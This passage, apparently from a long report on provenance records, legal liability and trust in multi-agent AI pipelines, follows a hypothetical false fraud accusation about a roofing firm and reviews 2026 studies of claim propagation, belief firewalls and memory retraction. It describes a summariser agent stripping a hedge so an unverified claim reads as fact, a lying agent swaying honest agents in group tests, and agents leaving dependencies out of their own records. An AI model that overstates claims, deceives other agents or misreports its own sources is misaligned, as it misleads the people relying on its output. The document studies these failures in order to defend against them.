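- each change to the wording or meaning
- each recipient, with the time of sending
- a signature, which ties the entry to the company that wrote it

Suppose the three companies had kept such records. The regulator's notice gave the fined firm's registration number as 4471, and Northgate's number is 8203.

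| Field | Alpha's entry | Beta's entry | Gamma's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | A-17 | B-52, from A-17 | G-90, from B-52 |
| Text | "Northgate Roofing appears to have been fined for fraud." | "Northgate Roofing was fined for fraud." | "Northgate Roofing was fined for fraud." |
| Originating agent and operator | Research agent, Alpha | Research agent, Alpha (the accusation); summariser, Beta (the certainty) | Same as B-52 |
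| Evidence | Regulator's notice, firm no. 4471 | A-17, with its link to the notice | B-52 |
| Support status | Unverified, matched by name only | Unverified, matched by name only | Unverified, matched by name only (left out of the report) |
| Change | New claim | Removed "appears to" | None |
| Recipient and time | Beta, 9:00 | Gamma, 9:01 | The buyer, 9:05 |
| Signature | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |

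Anyone who saw all three entries could find the mistake quickly, because 4471 is not Northgate's number. They could also see that Beta's agent stated the accusation more firmly without new evidence. But the buyer would see only what Gamma chose to include in its report.

### The PROV model

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance records. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains that PROV describes the world in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a sentence. An activity is whatever produces or changes an entity. PROV uses "agent" for anyone or anything with some responsibility for an activity, including a person, a program or a company.

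PROV connects them with a small set of relations. Alpha's matching step used the notice and generated A-17. The research agent took part in that step and acted on behalf of Alpha. B-52 derives from A-17. PROV also has labels for particular kinds of derivation, including quotation and revision. If Beta had labelled B-52 a quotation, a simple comparison with A-17 would have shown that the label was wrong.

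In the primer's main example, a blogger called Betty notices something odd in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She follows the records back to the company that drew the chart, finds nothing wrong there, and discovers that a government agency's dataset lacks figures for one postcode. The agency issues a revised dataset, and the company draws a new chart about a month after the first.

Betty had already copied a sentence from the article onto her blog. The blog's record links the sentence to the article, but nobody in the example tells her readers about the correction. PROV links each item to the earlier ones it came from, while a correction has to go from the earlier item to the later ones. The Northgate record therefore also needs a list of recipients.

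PROV also allows incomplete records. The newspaper in the example discloses nothing about its editorial process. Gamma could likewise publish a valid record that names Beta's summary as its source but leaves out whether anyone checked the summary.

### What a signature proves

To sign an entry, Alpha's software calculates a hash of the text, a short code that changes if even one character changes. It then processes the hash with a secret key that only Alpha holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that Alpha signed exactly that text. If Beta changed A-17 to read "was fined" and attributed the new wording to Alpha, the check would fail.

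Alpha's signature on A-17 would be valid even though the claim is false. C2PA, a coalition that writes provenance standards for digital content, makes this limit a design principle. Its specifications are meant to cover whether provenance data belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, but not whether the data are good or bad.

A signature also doesn't stop Alpha from later writing and signing a more flattering entry. Beta's copy of the original would expose the switch, so it helps if each company's entry includes the hash of the entry it received. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, suggests that companies also file records with a separate logging service, so that nobody could later deny that a record existed.

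Existing systems appear to offer less. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do. The descriptions of the systems it compares mention no signing or other protection against tampering, so whoever runs an agent could edit its log. This matters a lot to Northgate, though little to an engineer fixing their own software.

Wang and colleagues also separate the links in a record by how they arose. The software around Alpha's agent can automatically log that the agent opened the notice. But a person, another model or the agent itself has to judge whether the notice supports the sentence, and Wang and colleagues consider the agent's own word the weakest basis for that judgement. Alpha's evidence field shows the danger, because the notice led the agent to write A-17 but did not support an accusation against Northgate.

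Standards for AI agents are still at an early stage. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for the messages in an agent's session. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes required fields for an agent's identity, its actions, their outcomes and a level of trust. Both are individual proposals, with expiry dates in August and September 2026. Such formats would help to show that Alpha sent A-17 to Beta, but someone would still have to compare the sentence with the notice.

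### An experiment with unsupported claims

Records may also affect what agents do with a claim. Cao and Dou (2026) tested this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. They used only claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

Each claim passed through five agents in turn. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although it had nothing new to verify the claim with. In the text-only version, an agent received only the previous agent's words. In the other version, it also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return those fields with its own output.

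The agents ran on five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Some pipelines used the same model five times, and another used all five models in a fixed order. A separate model compared the last agent's output with the original claim, and counted the meaning as unchanged if each implied the other. Cao and Dou also measured unsupported additions, the share of an output's factual statements that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported.

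| Result after five stages | One model, text only | One model, with records | Five models, text only | Five models, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Original claim plus new information | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Unsupported additions | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

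These are large improvements, but one stage of the mixed pipeline did much worse than the others. Without records, the share of claims that kept their original meaning fell from 79.27 to 41.60 per cent at Mistral 7B, the fourth model. With records, Mistral returned a complete record in only 64.60 per cent of its outputs. The fifth model, Granite, scored 99.93 per cent, but the test compared its output only with the record it had received, so the score does not show that records survived all five stages. The models always ran in the same order, so the cause may be the fourth position rather than Mistral itself.

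The experiment does not show which part of the record helped. Agents with records had to fill in a separate field for the claim, which may have encouraged them to copy the claim regardless of what the other fields contained. Cao and Dou leave measuring each part's contribution to future work.

Most importantly for Northgate, the framework did not verify or block any claims. Unsupported claims still reached the end of the pipeline, with less distortion than before. With similar records, Gamma would probably have received "appears to have been fined for fraud" intact and labelled as unverified. The label might have led Gamma or the buyer to call the regulator, but the accusation would still have been false.

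Faithful copying would still strengthen Beta's claim to be a mere distributor and leave more of the responsibility with Alpha.

### Systems that can refuse a claim

*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes a system that blocks claims. Ordinary code, not the language model, determines which statements about a company the system may present as fact. A statement qualifies only if it has a registered source, an evidence record with a hash of the file, a specific company it applies to, and a verification state. Such a gate would have stopped A-17 if it had compared the registration numbers, but not if it had checked only that a notice existed.

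*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording changes within each agent as well as the messages between agents. The paper uses "belief" for a commitment that an agent stores and acts on, without implying that software believes things as people do. The record for each belief contains its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and a score for how easily somebody could manipulate it. A "cognitive firewall" rejects a large change in a belief if the evidence is weak and the message seems to exploit a vulnerability.

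In a prototype test on 1,013 cases of deception, the share of unsafe responses fell from 67.92 to 8.19 per cent, and the firewall wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless cases. Alpha's message was an honest mistake, so a firewall built to detect manipulation might have let it through. The log could still be useful, because it would show when Beta's agent went from uncertain to certain without new evidence. Li and colleagues accept that it would still be hard to attribute a later harm to a particular update.

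### What each legal rule needs from the record

The four views of responsibility depend on different facts, so they make different fields important.

| Rule | Main question | Most useful fields | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republication rule | Who repeated the claim, and to whom? | Text, recipients | Whether each company took reasonable care |
| Distributor liability | Who had reason to know that it was false, and when? | Evidence, support status, times | Whether the company "had" what its agent received |
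| Originator-only rule | Who made the claim, and who changed its meaning? | Originating agent, text, changes | Whether a change was large enough to matter |
| Responsibility for one's own agents | Who ran the agent? | Operator, signature | Whether the company chose and supervised its suppliers carefully |

The operator's name is the easiest of these facts to record and would often be the most useful to a victim. Scott Shambaugh could have learned from such a record who ran the agent that attacked him.

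Under distributor liability, a provenance record can change what a recipient had reason to know, as well as serve as evidence of it. In the original example, Beta received only a sentence, but with A-17's record it also received a link to the notice. If Beta's software opened the link, Beta arguably had reason to know of the mistake. If nothing opened it, Beta had only an easy way to find out, which helps Northgate more under the republication rule than under distributor liability.

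No field can show on its own that a company caused the loss. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can record that an agent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without that message. Northgate would still need the buyer's testimony that the accusation led it to cancel.

An expert could run Beta's agent again with a different input to see whether it would have kept "appears to", but one rerun would prove very little. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, had a language model build a database of linked facts and summaries twice from the same 300 medical abstracts, and the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Removing 61 abstracts changed only 6,248 items. The expert would have to run Beta's agent many times and report how often it dropped the words.

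### How a label of doubt can help one company and hurt another

Alpha's entry contains the label "unverified, matched by name only", which helps Alpha show that it warned Beta and never presented the sentence as established fact. The label doesn't excuse Alpha, since a jury might ask why a company that knew about the weakness didn't compare two numbers.

The same words are evidence that Beta had notice. "Matched by name only" identifies the likely mistake and suggests how to check for it, so it gives Northgate a better argument than "unverified" alone would.

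Gamma could have helped itself and warned the buyer by printing the label in the report. Gamma left it out, and its own signed entry proves that it had received the label. Without records, Beta and Gamma could both say they had never seen a sign of doubt.

Companies therefore have a reason to make labels vague. Alpha might mark everything "unverified" to protect itself, and Beta might ask its suppliers to send no labels. Industry standards could reduce this problem by requiring labels that describe what an agent did, such as "registration number matched" or "registration number not compared". Alpha would then have to write something false in a signed record to overstate how carefully it had checked a claim.

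### Sending a correction after the claim

Suppose the buyer tells Northgate why it cancelled, and Northgate sends Gamma proof of its registration number. Gamma can withdraw G-90, tell the buyer, and use the identifiers to trace the claim back to A-17. Alpha's list of recipients may show that it sent A-17 to eleven other customers unknown to Northgate. Alpha then withdraws the claim, and each company passes the withdrawal on to its own recipients. The correction stops at the first company that kept no list, and it doesn't reach anyone who received a copy by private email.

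A withdrawal also puts each recipient on notice, much as a complaint from Northgate would.

FIPA, an older standard for communication between agents, already includes a suitable message type, "disconfirm", which tells a recipient that something it believes is false. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) use it in *Honest but Wrong* to study when an honest speaker should retract a false statement. They prove that in their model, a duty to be honest when speaking never requires a retraction, because the speaker believed the statement when making it. They therefore add a duty not to leave others believing what the speaker no longer believes.

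In one example, a legal assistant tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days and then learns that it is 15. A theory based only on consequences requires the assistant to correct the mistake only while the client can still appeal. The added duty of honesty requires a correction even after the deadline has passed. In a pipeline the two approaches would differ less often, because a correction that comes too late to save Northgate's contract with one buyer may still protect its next job.

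### Copies in agents' memory

Agents often store what they learn and look it up later, so when a claim is withdrawn, their memories also have to reflect that. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems by giving each one an old policy and the policy that replaced it. None enforced the withdrawal in every case.

Two systems returned the old policy even though it was marked as no longer valid. Graphiti did so by default, and mem0 did so only after the researchers switched off its filter. Both ranked the old policy above the new one, and agents that relied on these systems chose the unsafe action in 43.1 per cent of trials. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2 per cent, because the text didn't show which policy was outdated. Filtering out the marked policies reduced the rate to zero.

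When Shen and colleagues instead described the change in ordinary prose, three of the systems never marked the old policy as invalid. A withdrawal of A-17 should therefore name the identifier and change its status in the database, because an agent that reads an apologetic email may still keep the accusation. Checking signatures would not help either, because A-17 would still be a genuine message from Alpha after Alpha withdrew it.

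Conclusions based on the claim are harder to find. If Gamma's agent had used A-17 to rate Northgate "high risk", deleting the sentence would leave the rating in place. In Choudhary's medical database, 61 of the abstracts came from papers that journals had retracted. Before any clean-up, 32.2 per cent of test searches returned something that no longer had support. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers reduced this to 28.0 per cent.

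Choudhary then had the model write a "receipt" for each item, listing every set of evidence that would be enough on its own to support it. An item stays if at least one set survives the retraction. This protects a claim that has separate support, such as a rating that also rests on a genuine court judgment. To test the receipts, Choudhary removed the evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Receipts for whole summaries were wrong about two thirds of the time, almost always because they kept material that should have been removed. Receipts for single sentences matched the test in 100 per cent of decided cases after the retractions, and in 88 per cent after a different kind of deletion. A fifty-sentence report from Gamma should therefore have fifty claim identifiers rather than one for the whole report.

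*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that withdraws every recorded belief derived from a false one and sets aside the summaries for rebuilding. It logs which actions somebody should compensate for and which are irreversible, but does not undo any itself. A cancelled contract might well count as irreversible. The system also cannot repair a conclusion if no one recorded where it came from.

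### Missing fields, secrets and costs

Agents are unreliable at filling in their own records. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), agents were told to declare any shared belief that a new claim relied on. In the basic set-up, agents using Qwen models made 78 claims and declared no such beliefs. Software that automatically logs what an agent reads would leave fewer gaps, but it would also list many documents that did not influence the claim.

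A company may deliberately leave fields out of a provenance record, sometimes for good reasons. C2PA's *Content Credentials* encourages developers to let creators choose whether to include certain provenance data, partly to protect privacy. A missing field is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing unless a contract or law required that field.

Full records can expose personal data, passwords, confidential documents and trade secrets. If Beta's entry names Alpha, for example, Gamma might start buying from Alpha directly, and Alpha's list of recipients is a list of its customers. Wang and colleagues suggest signing only a record's structure (its items, links and order), which may be enough to detect deletions without disclosing the contents. They warn that hiding information can also remove what an auditor needs. To pass on corrections, each company needs to know only its own supplier and customers,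 so Beta could forward a withdrawal to Gamma without naming Alpha.

The record can spread the accusation. If Alpha's withdrawal repeats the sentence about Northgate, someone who missed the original may read it there. A company that already holds the claim would usually need only an identifier and a short explanation.

Storage is a smaller problem. Choudhary estimates that the receipts cost about 30 cents for a database of 24,381 items. They took up about 10 per cent more of its storage than a plain list of sources would have. Paying people to check the receipts would cost much more.

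The strongest resistance may come from companies whose records would help the other side. Alpha would have good reason to delete its entry because it shows that the agent had the fined firm's registration number. Gamma would need that entry to recover Alpha's share of the damages, so it could refuse to buy findings without a signed record and keep its own copy of the record.

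## How far an agent should trust claims from other agents

Gamma's agent received a false accusation and put it in a report. Telling agents to reject false claims achieves little if they don't know which claims are false, and experiments from 2026 suggest that discussing a claim with other agents often doesn't help them find out.

### One liar among five agents

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents on 120 short stories in which characters move an object between containers. Each agent knew only what one character had seen, but together they knew enough to work out where the object ended up. They exchanged testimony, held three rounds of discussion and voted. Each story had an honest version and a dishonest one, in which one of the two agents that knew about the last move lied about it. In one story, Hannah and Lucas both see a turnip go from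 a green bottle to a green pantry. In the dishonest version, Hannah's agent reports that the turnip then went back to the bottle.

The researchers ran both versions on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, and counted the final votes of the four agents that were always honest. A majority needed three votes.

| Final result | All five honest | One liar |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.50% | 14.17% |
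| Majority for the liar's location | 4.44% | 43.33% |
| No consensus | 22.50% | 42.22% |
| Majority for another location | 0.56% | 0.28% |

Every agent still had access to the true testimony. The three agents that had not seen the last move mentioned the two witnesses about equally often, but 70.7 per cent of their statements endorsed the false testimony and 25.4 per cent endorsed the true one.

The fall in correct majorities makes the agents look worse than they were. Their instructions said that at most one of them might be unreliable, so either Hannah or Lucas could have been wrong. "Unknown" was a defensible answer, and many groups that reached no consensus may have reasoned well. The real failure is that so many groups took a side, and that they took the liar's side about three times as often as the honest witness's. One possible reason is that in every story at least one honest agent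 had last seen the object in the false location, before the final move. Mason, for instance, truthfully reported seeing the turnip in the bottle, and an out-of-date report like his can look like confirmation of the lie.

Yan and colleagues also limited the agents' reasoning, setting GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 to low effort and turning DeepSeek's reasoning off. Companies have released newer models since the tests in July 2026, so the best agents may already have lower error rates than these.

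In a further test with GPT-5.5, the liar gave its testimony and left before the discussion. The other four agents found the true location in 93 of the 120 stories when the departing agent had said nothing useful, but in only 37 when it had lied. The honest agents kept citing the lie to one another, and in the last round 197 of the 273 that cited it also endorsed it. A pipeline is similar, because Alpha's agent is no longer involved once it has sent its sentence to Beta's.

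Adding agents with no evidence of their own increased doubt but did not help groups find the truth. Three observers who only read the finished discussion reached a false majority in 18 runs, against 51 for the participants, but reached a true one about as often (32 runs against 31). When observers joined the discussion, false majorities fell by 90 per cent, but true ones fell too. If Gamma had a second agent read its reports, that agent might therefore block some false accusations, but it would probably block true ones as well.

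### Groups in which nobody lies

The experiments by Becker and colleagues are closer to the Northgate case, in which nobody meant to deceive anyone. Groups of three agents debated questions of common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgement. The number of agents in a group who had read a false passage supporting a wrong answer ranged from none to all three, and they had no warning that it might be false. For comparison, the researchers had three copies of the same model answer separately, with the same number misled, and took the majority answer. The difference between the two results shows the effect of the discussion.

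With one agent misled, discussion was never significantly better than separate answers. On the moral questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points when the group voted, because a lone misled agent can persuade the others in a debate but is outvoted when they answer separately. Discussion helped when most of the group was misled, raising accuracy by as much as 24 points under voting. Even so, groups in which all three agents had read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had not.

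Misled agents did more damage because they disagreed more often and because of when they spoke, not because they were unusually persuasive. An agent that disagreed with a misled agent switched to its answer no more often than to any other dissenter's. Others adopted a misled agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last in a round, and in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. Gamma's agent is in a worse position than any of these groups because it hears only one account.

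Becker and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was a sentence in the instructions warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents were misled and decided by vote, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and it caused no measurable loss when the passage was true. The second was a fourth agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. This never raised accuracy, perhaps because the other agents had already given their answers.

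The experiments used three openly available models. They also used only false passages that AI judges had confirmed as misleading, so an average false passage would do less harm. The warning may also help less in a pipeline. It could make Gamma's agent doubt the accusation, but an agent that knows nothing else about Northgate would still need another source to check whether the accusation is true.

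### Why three reports may count as one

Suppose three suppliers each tell Gamma that a regulator fined Northgate for fraud. Before reading their reports, Gamma thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that this is true, or odds of 1 to 4. Each supplier is four times as likely to report a fine if there was one as if there wasn't. One report therefore multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even and raises the probability to 50 per cent.

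If the three suppliers investigated separately, their reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. But if two of the suppliers copied Alpha, they would have sent the same sentence whether or not it was true, so those two reports multiply the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

Gamma receives three accusations in both situations. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule for combining reports can be right in both if it considers only what the reports contain and how accurate each source usually is. Gamma also needs to know each report's evidence root, meaning the first-hand observation or document to which Gamma can trace the claim.

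Many cases fall between copying and independence. If three agents separately read the regulator's notice, the second and third might correct a misreading by the first, but none of them can correct an error in the notice. In a simple statistical model, Bara shows that *n* such reports are worth *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That is *n* reports when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1.

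Bara measured this by having a small language model read memos about invented companies and estimate their revenue. Its errors were strongly correlated, partly because it tended to misread the same memo the same way each time. The estimates imply a ρ of about 0.81, so three readings of one memo count as about 1.14 independent reports, and a thousand count as less than 1.24. A similar discount would leave Gamma about 55 per cent sure of the accusation instead of 94 per cent.

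Treating reports based on the same memo as independent leads to extreme overconfidence. When Bara did this with 32 reports, a range that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time did so only 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.0 per cent for a single report. Treating reports as independent did no harm when each had its own memo.

Some language models, even when working alone, treat copies of one report as independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the claims after one news report and 71 per cent after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the figures were 21 and 90 per cent. Adding a note that all three reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference for either model. Gemini 2.5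 Pro accepted 76 per cent after three reports without the note and none with it.

Other results are more encouraging. Most of the models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) strongly discounted exact repetitions, but they also weighted messages by their claimed source, which nobody had authenticated. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) told newer models exactly how a set of reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then weighed the reports almost perfectly, while smaller models from the same two companies did not. The main obstacle for the best models may therefore be that nobody tells them which reports share a source, and Beta's message didn't include that information.

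### Rules for accepting a claim

The simplest rule is to trust other agents by default. This takes no effort and works well when the suppliers are good, but a single false claim can waste a lot of work. In a simulation described in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), agents set to trust a source that made a false statement wasted about 900 actions per run because of it, while agents set to distrust the source wasted none. The experiment could not measure what agents lose through distrust, because the genuine source offered no claims in the runs meant to test this. Gamma would lose a lot, because it sells other companies' findings and an agent that believed none of them would have nothing to put in a report.

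A more selective rule is to trust agents according to their record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, have a model do this in two steps. It first sees only how other agents answered earlier questions, and writes a profile of each one's reliability. It then receives the new question, the other agents' answers and the profiles, but not the history. Separating the steps stops the model from ignoring the history and choosing whichever new answer sounds best. In a test where one agent was always right and three gave plausible wrong answers, the profiles raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on general knowledge questions from 84.4 to 97.8 per cent. When all four agents were trying to be right, the gains were smaller, and on 40 science questions the profiles lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 92.5 to 85.0 per cent.

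Profiles fail when a reliable agent makes a mistake. When Zhou and colleagues had the agent with the good record give the wrong answer and the one with the bad record give the right answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can also build a good record by accepting only easy jobs. A good overall record can hide frequent mistakes about firms with similar names, so a profile would protect Northgate only if Gamma kept a separate score for findings about such firms.

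Weighting by evidence root means counting the evidence behind a claim, not the messages that repeat it. This would stop three copies of Alpha's sentence from persuading Gamma if Gamma could recognise them as copies, which is hard without a provenance record. Metales and colleagues used a text comparison that detected 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints, but none of 200 articles that an AI had reworded.

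Counting each source only once can also discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues told the models to do this even when reports with the same source label contained independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, and their answers became less accurate. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a guide to reviewing medical research, has a better approach. As *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it, reviewers link all the reports of one clinical trial but keep whatever useful information each adds.

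The rule has a more serious gap in Northgate's case. The accusation was based on a real notice from the regulator, and the mistake was connecting that notice to the wrong firm. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups of agents that read the same feed. The groups accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the agents voted or a judge with access to the original material decided. The paper suggests recording the connections an agent adds as well as the documents it uses. In Alpha's case, that would mean recording the step from "a roofing firm with a similar name" to "Northgate".

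The fourth rule is to check more carefully when more is at stake. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formula that resembles Learned Hand's test but allows for checks that miss some errors. Ignoring the agent's own errors, a check is worth making if

cost of the check ≤ loss from an error × chance that the claim is false × share of false claims the check catches.

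If a $5 register search catches every mistake and a false accusation costs its victim $100,000, Gamma should search whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 20,000. If the claim is instead about a firm's opening hours, and a mistake costs someone $20, it should search only when the chance is above 1 in 4.

Agents don't always apply this reasoning well. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) had seven models decide when to rely on, test or help an imperfect partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of the scenarios. But Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test. Over half of the models' unnecessary tests would have been useless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved the next decision.

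Claims may also need checking when agents agree. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, warns that if several agents start from the same wrong source, a large majority can reflect a single mistake. Three copies of Alpha's accusation would look unanimous, so an agent that checks only when others disagree might not check it.

A check also has to use different evidence. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, had two small models approve or reject changes to computer systems. When two different models relied on the same source, they approved 62.9 per cent of the unsafe changes. When one of them read an independent source, they approved 22.9 per cent. Switching to an independent source helped far more than switching to another model. Gamma would therefore gain much more by having the same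 model search the register than by asking a second model to review Beta's summary.

ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agents that don't know each other, already scales its checks to the value at risk. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), it uses customers' ratings for small jobs and stronger methods for large ones, such as having others rerun the work. But rerunning Alpha's matching step with the same notice and model might well return the same wrong firm.

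### What Beta and Gamma should do with the accusation

An agent that receives a claim can repeat it, attribute it to its source, qualify it, check it or withhold it. The four legal views create incentives for different choices.

| View | Beta's safest course | Gamma's safest course |
|---|---|---|
| Republication rule | Withhold the accusation, or send it only to customers who agree to check it | Check it, and withhold it if the check fails |
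| Distributor liability | Quote Alpha exactly, unless something in the message points to a mistake | Quote and name Alpha, and check if a label or document points to a mistake |
| Originator-only rule | Quote Alpha exactly and add nothing | Quote and name Alpha, without endorsing the claim |
| Responsibility for one's own agents | Keep "appears to", and test whether the summariser drops such words | Check it, as a careful employee would |

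Attribution helps mainly under distributor liability and the originator-only rule, but Beta should keep Alpha's qualifications under all four views. A company that lets its agents add their own doubts should also decide what happens after an agent adds one, since Northgate could use those doubts as evidence against the company.

Under the republication rule, Beta would do better to sign a contract that requires Gamma to search the register than to withhold every accusation, including true ones. The contract would help Beta argue that it took reasonable care.

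The companies don't need to know which rule a court will apply. If Beta quotes Alpha's sentence exactly, names Alpha and passes on the notice, it does about as well as it can under all four views without suppressing the claim. Gamma can then compare the registration numbers before the report goes out. If the numbers differ, Gamma should leave out the accusation and tell Beta and Alpha. If they match, it can report the fine and say how it confirmed the match.

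If Gamma can't finish the check because the register is offline, but the buyer has to sign today, Gamma could send a clearly labelled private warning of the kind that section 602 of the Restatement sometimes protects. If the report is less urgent, Gamma should wait.

### Is it unreasonable to rely on unchecked claims?

Northgate would probably cite these experiments to show that Beta and Gamma were negligent, since operators can now find fairly direct warnings in research on multi-agent systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns agents working across organisations, cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. An operator that reads such material can hardly claim it was unforeseeable that agents would repeat and confirm each other's mistakes.

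The experiments could also help Northgate avoid the problem Mark Walters had, who lost because he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done. Northgate could point to specific precautions, such as the one-sentence warning, which takes almost no effort to add, or a search of a source that Alpha's agent had not used. It would still need an expert to explain why these precautions suit a company like Gamma.

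Gamma can reasonably reply that none of the experiments measures how often a commercial research agent accuses the wrong firm. They involve turnips, invented people and passages chosen because they mislead, and several used small or older models. Most also appeared in the second half of 2026, and a court should judge a company by what it could have known when it sent the report. No company can check everything, and people reasonably rely on competent suppliers every day.

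This reply works for most claims. If Gamma repeats Alpha's finding that Northgate has twelve employees when it has eleven, Gamma has not been careless. The experiments don't show that relying on another agent is generally unreasonable, and under distributor liability they would not give Gamma reason to know that a particular sentence was false.

The reply is much weaker when a report accuses a named firm of fraud and a buyer will use that report to decide whether to hire the firm. The firm could lose a large contract over a mistake that a $5 search would probably have revealed. Gamma had only one account of the facts, and neither Beta's agreement nor a second model's approval would have added evidence. A jury could fairly find that sending the accusation unchecked was careless, unless Gamma had good evidence that Alpha's findings of this kind were almost always right.

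Beta can argue that it reasonably trusted Alpha to have matched the right firm, but that argument does not excuse the missing words.
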